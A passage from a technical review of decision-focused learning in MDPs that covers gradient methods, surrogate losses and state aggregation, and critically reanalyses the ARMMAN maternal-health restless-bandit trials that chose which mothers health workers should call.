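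- **Tuberculosis.** This is the health-worker problem.

Each experiment used seven training MDPs, one validation MDP and two test MDPs, with 100 trajectories each. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs. They also compared trajectories from a random policy with trajectories from a near-optimal policy computed from the true parameters.

All the data were synthetic, although the patients' basic transition probabilities came from an earlier study of tuberculosis treatment. To create the features, the researchers passed the true parameters through a random neural network and added noise three times as strong as the signal. The predictor was a much smaller network with a single layer of 16 units. Decision-focused learning can help most when, as here, the model is simple and the data are poor.

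They scored policies with the penalised form of importance sampling described earlier, which comes from *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020), a method designed for clinical records. If $r_{it}$ is the reward in log $i$ at step $t$ and $\rho_{it}$ is the importance weight of that log up to that step, the score is

$$\text{Eval}(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_{it}\,r_{it}}{\sum_i \rho_{it}} - \frac{\lambda_{\text{ESS}}}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}(\pi)}}, \qquad \text{ESS}(\pi) = \sum_t \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_{it}\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_{it}^2}.$$

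ESS is the *effective sample size*. At each step, 100 logs add 100 to it if their weights are equal, but only 1 if a single log has all the weight.

Softening the policy also helps here, because it gives some weight to every log instead of only those that match a deterministic plan.

The table gives the average score on the test MDPs, where higher is better. "Low-rank" refers to the Hessian approximation that uses the Woodbury identity.

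| Test and source of logs | Two-stage | Policy gradient, identity | Bellman, identity | Policy gradient, low-rank | Bellman, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.7 ± 1.2 | −9.6 ± 1.4 | −11.2 ± 1.2 | −11.3 ± 1.4 |
| Gridworld, near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.7 ± 0.8 | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Snares, random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
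| Snares, near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 4.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tuberculosis, random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 39.1 ± 1.7 | 38.4 ± 1.5 | 38.6 ± 1.6 |
| Tuberculosis, near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.7 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 40.8 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 |

The low-rank methods have a higher average than two-stage learning in all 12 comparisons. The identity approximation does worse than two-stage learning in all four snare comparisons but has the best score in three of the six rows. Wang and colleagues suggest that its noisier gradients may sometimes help it escape a local optimum.

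Most of the individual differences are uncertain. The ± figures for tuberculosis are standard errors, according to the appendix, and in most rows the ranges for two-stage and low-rank learning overlap. The clearest exception is snare finding with near-optimal logs, where the policy-gradient method scores 4.8 against 3.7. For tuberculosis, Wang and colleagues attribute much of the spread to differences between groups of patients. Comparing the methods run by run would remove that variation, but the paper gives only averages.

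The scoring method may also favour decision-focused learning, which trains on the same estimator used to score the test policies. Withholding the test trajectories prevents a model from fitting those logs, but the decision-focused learner may still have learned to stay close to logged behaviour, which reduces the penalty. Two-stage training doesn't reward this. The estimator is also biased when few logs influence the score. With only one log, the weights cancel and the score is that log's total reward minus the penalty, whatever the policy. Since the environments were simulated, running the policies in them would have settled the question, but the main results don't include this test.

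The training curves suggest that decision-focused learning's advantage had more than one cause. In the gridworld with near-optimal logs, two-stage learning reached a low prediction loss but scored poorly in evaluation even on the training MDPs, so accurate predictions did not lead to good decisions. In snare finding with random logs, two-stage learning did well on both measures in training and fell behind only on new parks, because its models generalised less well.

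### Tying decision value to likelihood

Futoma and colleagues give accuracy a much larger role. They look for the model with the highest likelihood among those whose policy reaches some minimum value. In practice, they maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}(\theta) + \lambda\,V(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the log-likelihood of the recorded observations and $V$ is the estimated value of the policy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives two-stage learning, while a very large $\lambda$ makes the likelihood irrelevant.

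Futoma and colleagues fit one model to records from one environment, without features for predicting new environments. They assume that a patient is always in one of a few hidden states, which determine both the measurements and the effects of treatment. The planner repeatedly picks the best of several options as it calculates values. Futoma and colleagues replace each choice with a weighted average that strongly favours the best option, so ordinary differentiation works. They also save time by updating the previous plan at each training step instead of planning from scratch.

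The researchers fit the predicted rewards separately by least squares and did not let the value term change them, because they were concerned that the learner would otherwise inflate the predictions. The score uses recorded rewards, so adding the same amount to every predicted reward would not improve it. Multiplying every predicted reward by a large number could improve it, because the softened choices would become closer to deterministic.

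The simplest tests of POPCORN use the tiger problem, in which an agent must open one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, and opening the tiger's door gives −5. Listening gives −0.1 and provides a noisy clue about where the tiger is. In one variant, listening produces two numbers, only one of which is related to the tiger. The irrelevant number is less noisy, so a model with only two hidden states can increase its likelihood more by representing that number than by representing the clue. Two-stage learning represented the irrelevant number and produced a poor policy, whereas POPCORN used the two states to represent the clue.

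In another variant, a negative number means the first door is safe and a positive number means the second is. The numbers come from a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve. Two-stage learning recovered the two curves, but they don't correspond to the doors, and its policy earned −0.57. POPCORN earned 0.50, though its average log-likelihood was lower, at −0.92 compared with −0.76 for two-stage learning. Training on value alone gave nearly the same result as POPCORN in this variant, but it produced noticeably less accurate models in the other two variants.

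Futoma and colleagues also used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 true states, but gave the model only five. The two-stage policy was barely better than choosing treatments at random. POPCORN and value-only training reached similar, higher values, although all the policies were far from optimal. Unlike the scores in Wang and colleagues' table, these values came from running the finished policies in the simulator.

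The last experiment used records of 10,142 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The model chose among 20 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The estimator was at first too noisy to use, so the researchers added the effective-sample-size penalty and ruled out treatments that clinicians had less than a 3% probability of choosing. POPCORN's policies then had higher estimated values than the two-stage policies.

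With a small $\lambda$, POPCORN often forecast the patients' measurements about as well as two-stage learning. The value-only model made nonsensical forecasts of blood pressure and urine output, with errors several orders of magnitude larger. It also did much worse when the researchers kept its dynamics and changed the goal to avoiding high lactate. These results support keeping a likelihood term when clinicians will inspect or reuse a model. They are weaker evidence about whether patients would benefit, because the policy values were estimated from old records and nobody was treated according to the policies.

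### Differentiating the optimal value function

Nikishin and colleagues study an agent that keeps acting in the real environment while it learns. It can check its model against new experience, so it doesn't depend on off-policy evaluation of a fixed set of logs.

They differentiate the optimal value function and then derive the policy from it. At a temperature of 1, the value function satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\theta}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

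The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the value of the best next action. Moving everything to one side gives an equation $f(\theta, Q^*) = 0$, and implicit differentiation gives

$$\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

The term on the right describes how a change in the model affects a single step of planning. The inverse adds up the consequences over all later steps, so it matters more as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

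For larger problems, the method represents $Q$ with a neural network and trains the model to reduce the Bellman error on real transitions. Training the model to maximise the reward directly also worked but needed more samples. The method replaces the inverse with the identity matrix and makes only one update to $Q$ for each update to the model.

The experiments used cart-pole, where the highest possible return is 500, with ten random seeds per setting. One set limited the number of units in each hidden layer of the model, and another added between 16 and 512 random numbers to the state. Decision-focused training gave higher returns than likelihood training when the model was small, and the random numbers affected it less. Value-equivalent training failed whenever random numbers were added. The comparison with likelihood training gave similar results on half-cheetah, with five runs per setting.

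One decision-trained model with only one unit per hidden layer led to the full return of 500, even though it predicted a nearly constant cart velocity and an unrealistic cart position. More generally, the decision-trained models had a larger squared prediction error than a model with random weights. Nikishin and colleagues used no prediction loss to keep the forecasts realistic, whereas Wang and colleagues and Futoma and colleagues did.

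The value functions also tended to be too high, so Nikishin and colleagues had to use double Q-learning, a standard correction that uses two value estimates to limit overestimation. They suspect that training a model to maximise returns makes this bias worse.

They found no clear benefit from computing the inverse instead of using the identity matrix, either in cart-pole or in a two-state MDP where they added noise to the planner's solution. This may be because the Hessians of neural networks are often nearly singular, which makes their inverses unreliable. It may also be because the curvature is informative only close to the exact optimum, which a planner that makes one update at a time does not reach. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate Hessian had a consistent advantage only in snare finding, so it is unclear how often the extra computation is worthwhile.

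## Can the gradient be computed for large problems?

Differentiating through a planner takes a lot of computation when the MDP has many states and actions. If the policy has one parameter for each state-action pair, the Hessian from the previous section has one row and one column per pair. A shop with 36 possible stock levels and 31 possible order sizes has 1,116 pairs, so its Hessian has about 1.2 million entries. Wang and colleagues' low-rank approximation avoids inverting the full matrix, but it only estimates the gradient from simulated trajectories.

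Zhao and colleagues rewrite the planning problem so that computing an exact gradient needs a matrix with one row per state, which for the shop is 36 by 36. They then shrink the matrix further by merging similar states. In their largest test, training became much faster only when they merged states.

### Planning over visit counts

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

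$$y(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The policy's value is then $r^\top y$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,y(s,a)$ over all pairs. This is linear in $y$, so a planner can search over visit counts instead of policies.

It can't choose the counts freely, because an agent must arrive in a state before it can act there. If $d_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the counts must satisfy a *flow constraint* for every state:

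$$\sum_a y(s,a) = d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, y(s',a').$$

The left side counts the visits to $s$, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. Collecting the constraints into a matrix $H_\theta$, which depends on the predicted transition probabilities, turns planning into a linear programme:

$$y_\theta^* = \arg\max_{y \ge 0}\; r_\theta^\top y \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_\theta\, y = d_0.$$

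The share of visits to a state in which the agent takes each action gives the policy.

### A matrix with one row per state

The feasible set of a linear programme is a region with flat sides, and some corner is always optimal. With one constraint per state, a corner has no more non-zero entries than there are states. Zhao and colleagues assume the process can start in any state, so every state gets some visits. Each corner therefore uses exactly one action in each state, which makes it a deterministic policy.

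The state-action pairs that the optimal corner uses form the *optimal basis*. Keeping only their columns of $H_\theta$ leaves a square matrix $H_\theta^B$ with one row per state, and the visit counts are $y_\theta^B = (H_\theta^B)^{-1} d_0$. Differentiating the constraint $H_\theta^B\, y_\theta^B = d_0$ gives

$$\frac{dy_\theta^B}{d\theta} = -\left(H_\theta^B\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial H_\theta^B}{\partial\theta}\, y_\theta^B.$$

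This formula is exact as long as a small change in the prediction leaves the basis, and so the policy, unchanged. Zhao and colleagues use the term "basis region" for the set of predictions that share a basis.

If a traveller takes the ten-step road and the predicted probability of success at each step is $p$, the predicted probability of reaching position $k$ is $p^k$. The expected number of arrivals is $p^{10}$, and its derivative at 0.93 is $10 \times 0.93^9 = 5.2$. This derivative measures how the *predicted visits* respond to the prediction while the policy stays fixed, whereas the derivative in the previous section measured how a softened policy responds.

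### Why unknown rewards give no gradient

The formula for the visit counts contains the transition probabilities but not the rewards. If only the rewards are unknown, a small change in the predicted rewards changes neither the basis nor the visit counts, so the gradient is zero. A larger change may switch the basis, but the derivative does not exist at the switch.

*You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) explains this geometrically. Each constraint that holds with equality removes a direction in which the solution can move, and at a corner no direction is left. In the shop, 36 flow constraints and 1,080 unused state-action pairs fix all 1,116 visit counts. The paper also proves that training can stall in the same way in non-linear convex problems when enough constraints hold with equality. Changing the transition probabilities avoids the stall because it moves the corner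 itself.

The usual remedy for unknown rewards is to add a small quadratic term to the planner's objective. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) show in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* that the gradient often remains zero even with this term. In their one-variable example, the planner picks $w$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $\hat{c}w$, where $\hat{c}$ is a predicted cost. Suppose the true cost is 1, so the best choice is 0, but the prediction is −0.5 and the planner picks 1. Adding $0.1w^2$ to the objective makes the choice vary smoothly only for predictions between −0.2 and 0, so at −0.5 the planner still picks 1 and the gradient is still zero.

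Mandi and colleagues recommend training on a *surrogate loss*, which has a useful slope where regret is flat. A surrogate by Elmachtoub and Grigas has the gradient $2\,[w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat{c} - c)]$, where $c$ is the true cost and $w^*$ is the planner's choice. In the example this equals −2, so gradient descent raises the prediction $\hat{c}$, as it should. The formula requires the true cost during training, which becomes important when the unknown is a person's reward function.

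A surrogate can also restore the gradient while making the predictions meaningless. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* describes a choice between two agents, A and B, where A is correct because it has the lower cost. Minimising the predicted cost of A minus that of B always leads to the right choice, but it drives the prediction for A towards minus infinity and the prediction for B towards plus infinity.

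### A predicted plan that looks too good

When transition probabilities are unknown, the gradient exists but can point in the wrong direction. The obvious loss is $-r_{\text{true}}^\top y_\theta^*$, which applies the true rewards to the predicted visit counts. Those counts satisfy the predicted flow constraints but generally not the true ones, so their total reward can exceed what any policy could earn in reality.

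On the ten-step road, this loss is the negative of the road's predicted value, so a learner could lower it just by predicting a higher value.

Zhao and colleagues correct the loss with two further terms, in what they call an *augmented Lagrangian* surrogate:

$$L(y_\theta^*) = -r_{\text{true}}^\top y_\theta^* + (H_{\text{true}}\, y_\theta^* - d_0)^\top \nu^* + \rho\, \lVert H_{\text{true}}\, y_\theta^* - d_0 \rVert^2.$$

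For each state, the vector $H_{\text{true}}\, y_\theta^* - d_0$ gives the number of predicted visits minus the number that the true dynamics would produce. The dual solution $\nu^*$ gives the true optimal value of each state, so the middle term penalises each excess visit by the value of that state. The last term penalises any mismatch, in either direction, with weight $\rho$.

The table shows both losses on the road, with $\rho = 1$.

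| Predicted chance per step | Choice | Regret | Uncorrected loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | sure payment | 0.084 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| 0.93 | road | 0 | −0.484 | −0.484 |
| 0.96 | road | 0 | −0.665 | −0.478 |
| 0.99 | road | 0 | −0.904 | −0.451 |

At 0.96, the prediction overstates the road's value by 0.181. The middle term adds that amount back, and the penalty adds 0.006. The corrected loss is lowest at the true probability.

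Zhao and colleagues prove that this holds in general, for any positive $\rho$. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the true optimal values of states and actions, the excess of the loss over its minimum is

$$\sum_{s,a} y_\theta^*(s,a)\,\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big] + \rho\, \lVert H_{\text{true}}\, y_\theta^* - d_0 \rVert^2.$$

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when the prediction is correct. Their sum is the regret of the chosen policy, but calculated with predicted visits instead of true ones. The penalty is a kind of prediction loss that counts errors only where the predicted plan goes. This is why the corrected loss differs between 0.96 and 0.99, although both lead to the same choice and have zero regret.

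The theorem does not give the corrected loss an advantage over an ordinary prediction loss, which also has its minimum at the true parameters. Decision-focused learning can help only when some error remains, and the theorem does not establish which wrong prediction would then have the lowest corrected loss. It also does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the minimum. In the road example, the corrected loss is flat for every prediction below 0.912, because a traveller who takes the payment never visits the road. Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the process can start anywhere helps, because if a few travellers began partway along the road, the predicted visits would depend on $p$ even when the planner chose the payment at the start.

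### Jumps between policies

The corrected loss still jumps when the basis changes. In the road example, it drops from −0.400 to about −0.482 as the prediction passes 0.912. The gradient on either side contains no information about the jump.

Zhao and colleagues try to soften these jumps by *random row sketching*. At each training step, they replace the flow constraints with fewer constraints, each a random weighted sum of the originals. They solve the resulting linear programme for eight different sets of random weights and average the visit counts. Each sketch has only 10% or 20% as many constraints as the original problem, so it may have no finite solution. To prevent this, they also require the total number of visits to equal $1/(1-\gamma)$, as it must in any real plan. Different sketches can select different bases, so the average is less likely to change abruptly.

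This smoothing is unproven. An average of finitely many solutions can still jump, and it need not satisfy the flow constraints, so the theorem about the minimum does not apply to the sketched loss. Zhao and colleagues list the discontinuity as a limitation that is hard to solve in practice. The evidence for sketching is that mean regret fell on CartPole and the two smaller versions of the inventory problem. On the largest version it rose from 40.7 to 48.6, although that difference is only about one standard error.

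### Grouping the states

A matrix with one row per state is still too large when there are many thousands of states. *State aggregation* replaces them with $M$ groups. Zhao and colleagues use soft groups, so that a state can belong 70% to one group and 30% to another. If $W_{sm}$ is the share of state $s$ in group $m$, the probability of moving from group $m$ to group $n$ after action $a$ is

$$\hat{P}(n \mid m,a) = \frac{\sum_{s,s'} W_{sm}\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{s'n}}{\sum_s W_{sm}}.$$

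The reward of a group is the corresponding weighted average of its states' rewards. This gives a smaller MDP with its own linear programme, and computing the gradient requires only an $M$ by $M$ matrix. The method then distributes the visits to each group over its states.

The shares are adjustable and change smoothly, so the training signal that improves the predictions also improves the grouping. In principle, the learner can merge states that call for the same action and separate those that don't. In the inventory problem, learning the groups reduced regret from 63.0 with ten fixed groups, where each state belonged to only one group, to 15.0 with ten soft groups.

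Soft groups require an approximation because projecting the original constraints directly onto overlapping groups does not produce a valid MDP. Under that projection, 61.8% of the training solutions were visit counts that no policy could achieve. Zhao and colleagues drop the overlap terms, which made the visit counts achievable within the smaller MDP and cut regret from 24.1 to 15.0. The counts may still be infeasible once they are spread back over the original states.

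Wang and colleagues dismissed the linear programme for continuous states because it would have infinitely many constraints. Zhao and colleagues address this by describing the visit counts as a weighted sum of a limited number of functions learned by neural networks, and by checking the flow constraints only on average.

### Inventory, cliffs and CartPole

Zhao and colleagues ran three tests, each with ten random seeds. They compared their methods with two-stage learning and with an older gradient method that differentiates through the full system, using a quadratic relaxation of the planning problem. They did not include Wang and colleagues' low-rank approximation, which takes less computation, so the speed comparisons below do not show how the new method compares with it.

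**Inventory.** A shop must predict average demand to decide how much to order. With 36 stock levels, aggregation into 30 groups gave a regret of about 13%, close to that of the older gradient and modestly better than that of two-stage learning. The larger versions had 51 and 101 levels. The table gives regret with its standard error, then training time in seconds.

| Method | 51 levels | Time | 101 levels | Time |
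|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 24.5 ± 4.6 | 68 | 53.8 ± 7.7 | 227 |
| Older gradient | 19.1 ± 2.2 | 3,649 | 44.5 ± 5.8 | 34,791 |
| Linear programme | 23.1 ± 3.3 | 972 | 40.7 ± 4.9 | 19,915 |
| With sketching | 19.4 ± 2.4 | 898 | 48.6 ± 5.7 | 13,791 |
| With sketching and 30 groups | 19.2 ± 2.8 | 848 | 39.2 ± 5.2 | 863 |

At 101 levels, training with 30 groups was about 40 times faster than with the older gradient. The linear programme without groups made training only 1.7 times faster, compared with about 8 times at 36 levels. Training also has to build and solve the planning problem at every step, and a smaller matrix for the gradient does not reduce that work. Two-stage learning was still almost four times faster than the grouped method. The grouped method had lower regret than two-stage learning, but the difference is about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent,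 so the evidence is only suggestive.

In the cliff-walking experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 48 cells along the edge of a cliff. In clear weather the short path is fairly safe, but on ice a detour is often better. The agent has to predict the chance of slipping from weather features. Most training examples had clear weather, while all the test examples had ice in the middle of the path, and the features for these two conditions came from the same distribution. The test therefore favours a learner that tends to choose the detour, even if it performs worse in clear weather. Aggregation lowered regret compared with two-stage learning, while the linear programme alone helped only slightly. In an earlier version of the experiment, all the aggregated methods beat two-stage learning on all ten seeds, with regrets between 7.2 and 7.9 compared with 14.8.

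The CartPole test produced the largest differences. Regret was about 3 with aggregation, 10 with the older gradient and 45 with two-stage learning. The linear programme had a regret of about 24 without sketching and 9 with it. Aggregation also trained 7.5 times faster than the older gradient.

In CartPole, the reward depends on the angle of the pole and not on the action, so the linear programme could not rank the two actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the planner a bonus for imitating the recorded behaviour. They call the programme a heuristic because one of its estimated coefficients weights the actions inconsistently. Their two-stage baseline used the same bonus and the same imitation-trained features but kept those features fixed, so the gap between 45 and 3 shows the benefit of training the features further on reward. It does not show how the method compares with an accurately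 fitted model of the cart. Zhao and colleagues tested such a model separately, and it earned less reward than the two-stage baseline, but with different data and only five seeds.

### Flat losses and prediction gradients

Even a gradient that can be computed quickly may be too small to learn from. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* measures this on problems with a single decision. In a portfolio problem, the decision loss was extremely flat, with curvature close to zero in almost every direction. In a problem of allocating an advertising budget, the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than that of the decision loss, and the two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions.

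Because the two gradients differ in size, the weights in a mixed loss don't show how much each loss contributes to a step. If the prediction gradient is 100 times larger than the decision gradient, a prediction loss with a weight of 0.1 still contributes ten times as much as a decision loss with a weight of 1.

The paper's own method scales both gradients to length 1 and follows the direction halfway between them. In one variant, the influence of the prediction gradient fades after about 50 passes through the data. The table shows regret as a fraction of the worst possible regret, averaged over ten runs. The guided column is for the variant without fading, but the two variants had similar results.

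| Problem | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Sum, 10% decision | Sum, 90% decision | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Knapsack, unequal weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| Advertising budget | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.337 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| Budget with 500 irrelevant targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.571 | 0.405 | 0.278 |
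| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.504 |

On the knapsacks, any mixture did better than either loss alone. On the advertising budget, a sum that was mostly prediction loss lost much of the benefit of decision-focused training, so no single weighting suited every problem. The portfolio results hardly differ. Many of the other differences are also uncertain. On the knapsacks, for example, the reported standard errors are about 0.3 for each loss alone.

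Guiding the gradient does not help where the decision loss is flat. The length of each step is the geometric mean of the lengths of the prediction and decision gradients, so it is zero whenever the decision gradient is zero. A plain weighted sum of the two would still produce a step there, because the prediction gradient remains. The paper's convergence proof covers only the variant without fading, and it guarantees only that training approaches a point where no small step improves both losses. A point on a flat stretch of the decision loss meets that condition even if the decision there is poor.

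## Has decision-focused learning helped outside simulation?

Researchers have tested decision-focused learning on real people in a maternal health programme in India. In a randomised trial, mothers stayed more engaged with the programme when a decision-focused model chose whom health workers should call than when the workers made no such calls. The evidence that decision-focused learning did better than two-stage learning is weaker, because the main tests compare each method only with no calls from health workers.

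ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs the programme, which sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of them live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can encourage a mother to continue, but the workers can call only a few hundred of the many thousands of mothers each week.

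### Choosing whom to call

This planning problem is a *restless multi-armed bandit*. It consists of many separate MDPs, called arms, and the planner can act on at most $K$ of them at each step. The arms are "restless" because they change state even when the planner does not act on them.

Here each arm is a mother and each step is a week. She is *engaging* if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week, and *not engaging* otherwise. The planner earns a reward of 1 for each week she is engaging. The four unknowns in her transition model are the probabilities that she is engaging next week from each of the two states, with and without a call.

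Only the budget links the mothers' MDPs, but this link makes exact planning infeasible, since 3,000 mothers have $2^{3000}$ possible combinations of states. The usual shortcut is the *Whittle index*, a priority score for each mother. Suppose the planner received a subsidy $m$ for each week it did not call her. The index of her current state is the smallest subsidy that would make not calling as good as calling. Each week, the workers call the $K$ mothers with the highest indices. This rule is not always optimal, but under some technical conditions it approaches the optimum as the number of mothers grows.

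For a mother who is not engaging, the index has a simple formula if a call would help her at least as much now as it would when she is engaging. Write $p_N^1$ and $p_N^0$ for her chances of engaging next week with and without a call, and $p_E^0$ for her chance of staying engaged without one. Then

$$W(N) = \frac{\gamma\,(p_N^1 - p_N^0)}{1 - \gamma\,(p_E^0 - p_N^0)}.$$

The numerator is the immediate effect of the call. The denominator is smaller and the index is higher when engagement tends to last. The table compares two invented mothers at $\gamma = 0.99$.

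| | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging without a call | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of engaging with a call | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Chance of staying engaged without a call | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Whittle index | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The call has a larger immediate effect on mother A, but mother B has the higher index because she is likely to keep listening once she starts. The planner would still choose B if the model predicted a 0.75 chance of her staying engaged instead of 0.90. It would switch to A only if that prediction fell below about 0.73.

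### Making the index differentiable

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, train a neural network to predict the four probabilities from facts such as a mother's age, income and stage of pregnancy. The training signal can't pass through the usual planner because the search for the index has no derivative and the choice of the top $K$ mothers is discontinuous.

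They solve the first problem by writing the index as the solution of a few linear equations. For a mother like A or B, three equations hold when the subsidy $m$ equals the index:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(N) &= m + \gamma\left[p_N^0\,V(E) + (1-p_N^0)\,V(N)\right] \\
V(N) &= \gamma\left[p_N^1\,V(E) + (1-p_N^1)\,V(N)\right] \\
V(E) &= 1 + m + \gamma\left[p_E^0\,V(E) + (1-p_E^0)\,V(N)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

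The first two lines give the values of not calling and of calling a mother who is not engaging, which are equal by the definition of the index. The third gives the value of not calling a mother who is engaging. Solving for the unknowns $m$, $V(N)$ and $V(E)$ gives the formula above for $m$. Implicit differentiation then gives the rate at which $m$ changes with each probability. For mother B, raising the predicted chance of staying engaged by 0.01 raises the index by about 0.034.

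For the second problem, they soften the choice, as on the ten-step road, so that each mother has a probability of receiving a call.

The method handles each mother, or arm, separately, so its computation grows linearly with the number of arms. Earlier methods, including the one in *Learning MDPs from Features*, treat all the arms as a single MDP, so their computation grows exponentially. They were about 100 times slower with 20 arms and failed to run with 30.

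### Results from old records

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on records from an earlier ARMMAN study, in which health workers had called mothers in a fixed order. They divided the mothers into groups of 639, with a budget of 18 calls a week for seven weeks. By their off-policy estimate, decision-focused learning would have led the mothers in a group to listen to about 50 more messages than with no calls. Two-stage learning would have added only about 15, no more than choosing mothers at random.

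The two models chose different people. For example, 13% of the mothers selected by two-stage learning had already given birth, compared with 2.8% of those selected by decision-focused learning.

The printed formula for the off-policy estimate normalises the weights separately for each mother. Each mother in the ARMMAN data has only one log, so the formula would give every policy the same score. The actual calculation must therefore have differed, perhaps by pooling records across mothers. A second evaluation, using a simulator built from the records, also favoured decision-focused learning.

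The advantage of decision-focused learning was larger when the training data had fewer trajectories. Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 arms. The advantage was largest with two trajectories per arm and shrank as they added more, up to 200.

They also trained models for one weekly budget and tested them with another. Performance fell by at most 6%, so a programme whose staffing changes may not need to retrain the model immediately.

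### The trial with 9,000 mothers

Verma and colleagues then ran the randomised trial, with three groups of 3,000 mothers. In two of the groups, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks. They chose whom to call using indices from a two-stage model in one group and from a decision-focused model in the other. The third group received no such calls. All the mothers continued to receive automated messages and could request a live call. The researchers followed everyone for another four weeks after the calls ended.

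Both models learned from five weeks of records on 19,944 earlier mothers. Only 3% of the recorded transitions followed a call, so the data contained little information about the effect of calling.

The main outcome was the *cumulative engagement drop*. It rises by 1 for each week in which a mother who was engaging at the start is not engaging, and falls by 1 for each week in which a mother who was not engaging at the start is engaging. A "drop prevented" is therefore one extra week of engagement, and one mother can account for several.

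| | No calls | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative drops | 1,765 | 1,584 | 1,205 |
| Drops prevented, compared with no calls | – | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| p-value, compared with no calls | – | 0.48 | 0.024 |

The original trial paper counts both figures against the group without calls, so the difference between the two methods is 379 drops. The paper's regression results confirm this baseline. The estimated effects per mother are 0.19 for decision-focused learning and 0.06 for two-stage learning, which come to about 570 and 180 drops prevented across 3,000 mothers. *Decisions and Deployment*, a 2026 review of the project, describes the 560 as drops prevented "compared to the TS group", meaning the two-stage group, which makes 560 sound like the difference between the methods.

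The decision-focused group gained about one extra week of engagement for every three scheduled calls, while the two-stage group gained one for every ten.

### Did it do better than two-stage learning?

Only one method had a statistically significant effect, but this does not show that the two methods differed significantly from each other. Verma and colleagues report no direct test of the difference in engagement drops, but their figures allow an approximate one. The two p-values imply that each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.085 weeks per mother. The difference between the methods is 0.13 weeks and should have a similar standard error, since the groups are the same size. That gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

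The published p-values also warrant some caution. A footnote in the significance section refers to an erratum, and the regression coefficients are printed as positive, although a reduction in drops should have a negative coefficient under the stated definition.

The paper directly compares how mothers' listening changed under the two methods in the two weeks after a live call. Mothers in the decision-focused group increased their listening by about 17 seconds per message, compared with 7 seconds in the two-stage group, a statistically significant difference. However, the two models selected different mothers. If one model tended to select mothers after a week when they had listened unusually little, their listening might have recovered more even without a call.

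A better comparison would use similar mothers who received no call. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) find these mothers by running the same selection rule on the group without calls. They then compare the mothers whom workers called with those the rule selects in the other group. This removes the noise from mothers whom the rule would never have selected. In their experiments, it usually made confidence intervals less than half as wide.

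The trial's original significance tests assumed that participants' outcomes were independent, but with a fixed budget, one mother's chance of a call depends on who else is in her group. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, point out that each group therefore provides only one independent sample of how a policy performs, however many people it contains. Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the ARMMAN trial with methods that allow for this dependence and confirmed its earlier conclusions.

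### Two-stage learning in an earlier trial

Two-stage learning had done much better in an earlier trial of the same programme. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. One received no extra calls, one received calls in a fixed order, and one received calls chosen by a two-stage model. For seven weeks, workers made about 225 calls a week in each of the last two groups.

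Calls chosen by the two-stage model reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044). Calling mothers in a fixed order reduced them by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. The model's choice of mothers therefore seems to have mattered, although its advantage over the fixed order was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.098).

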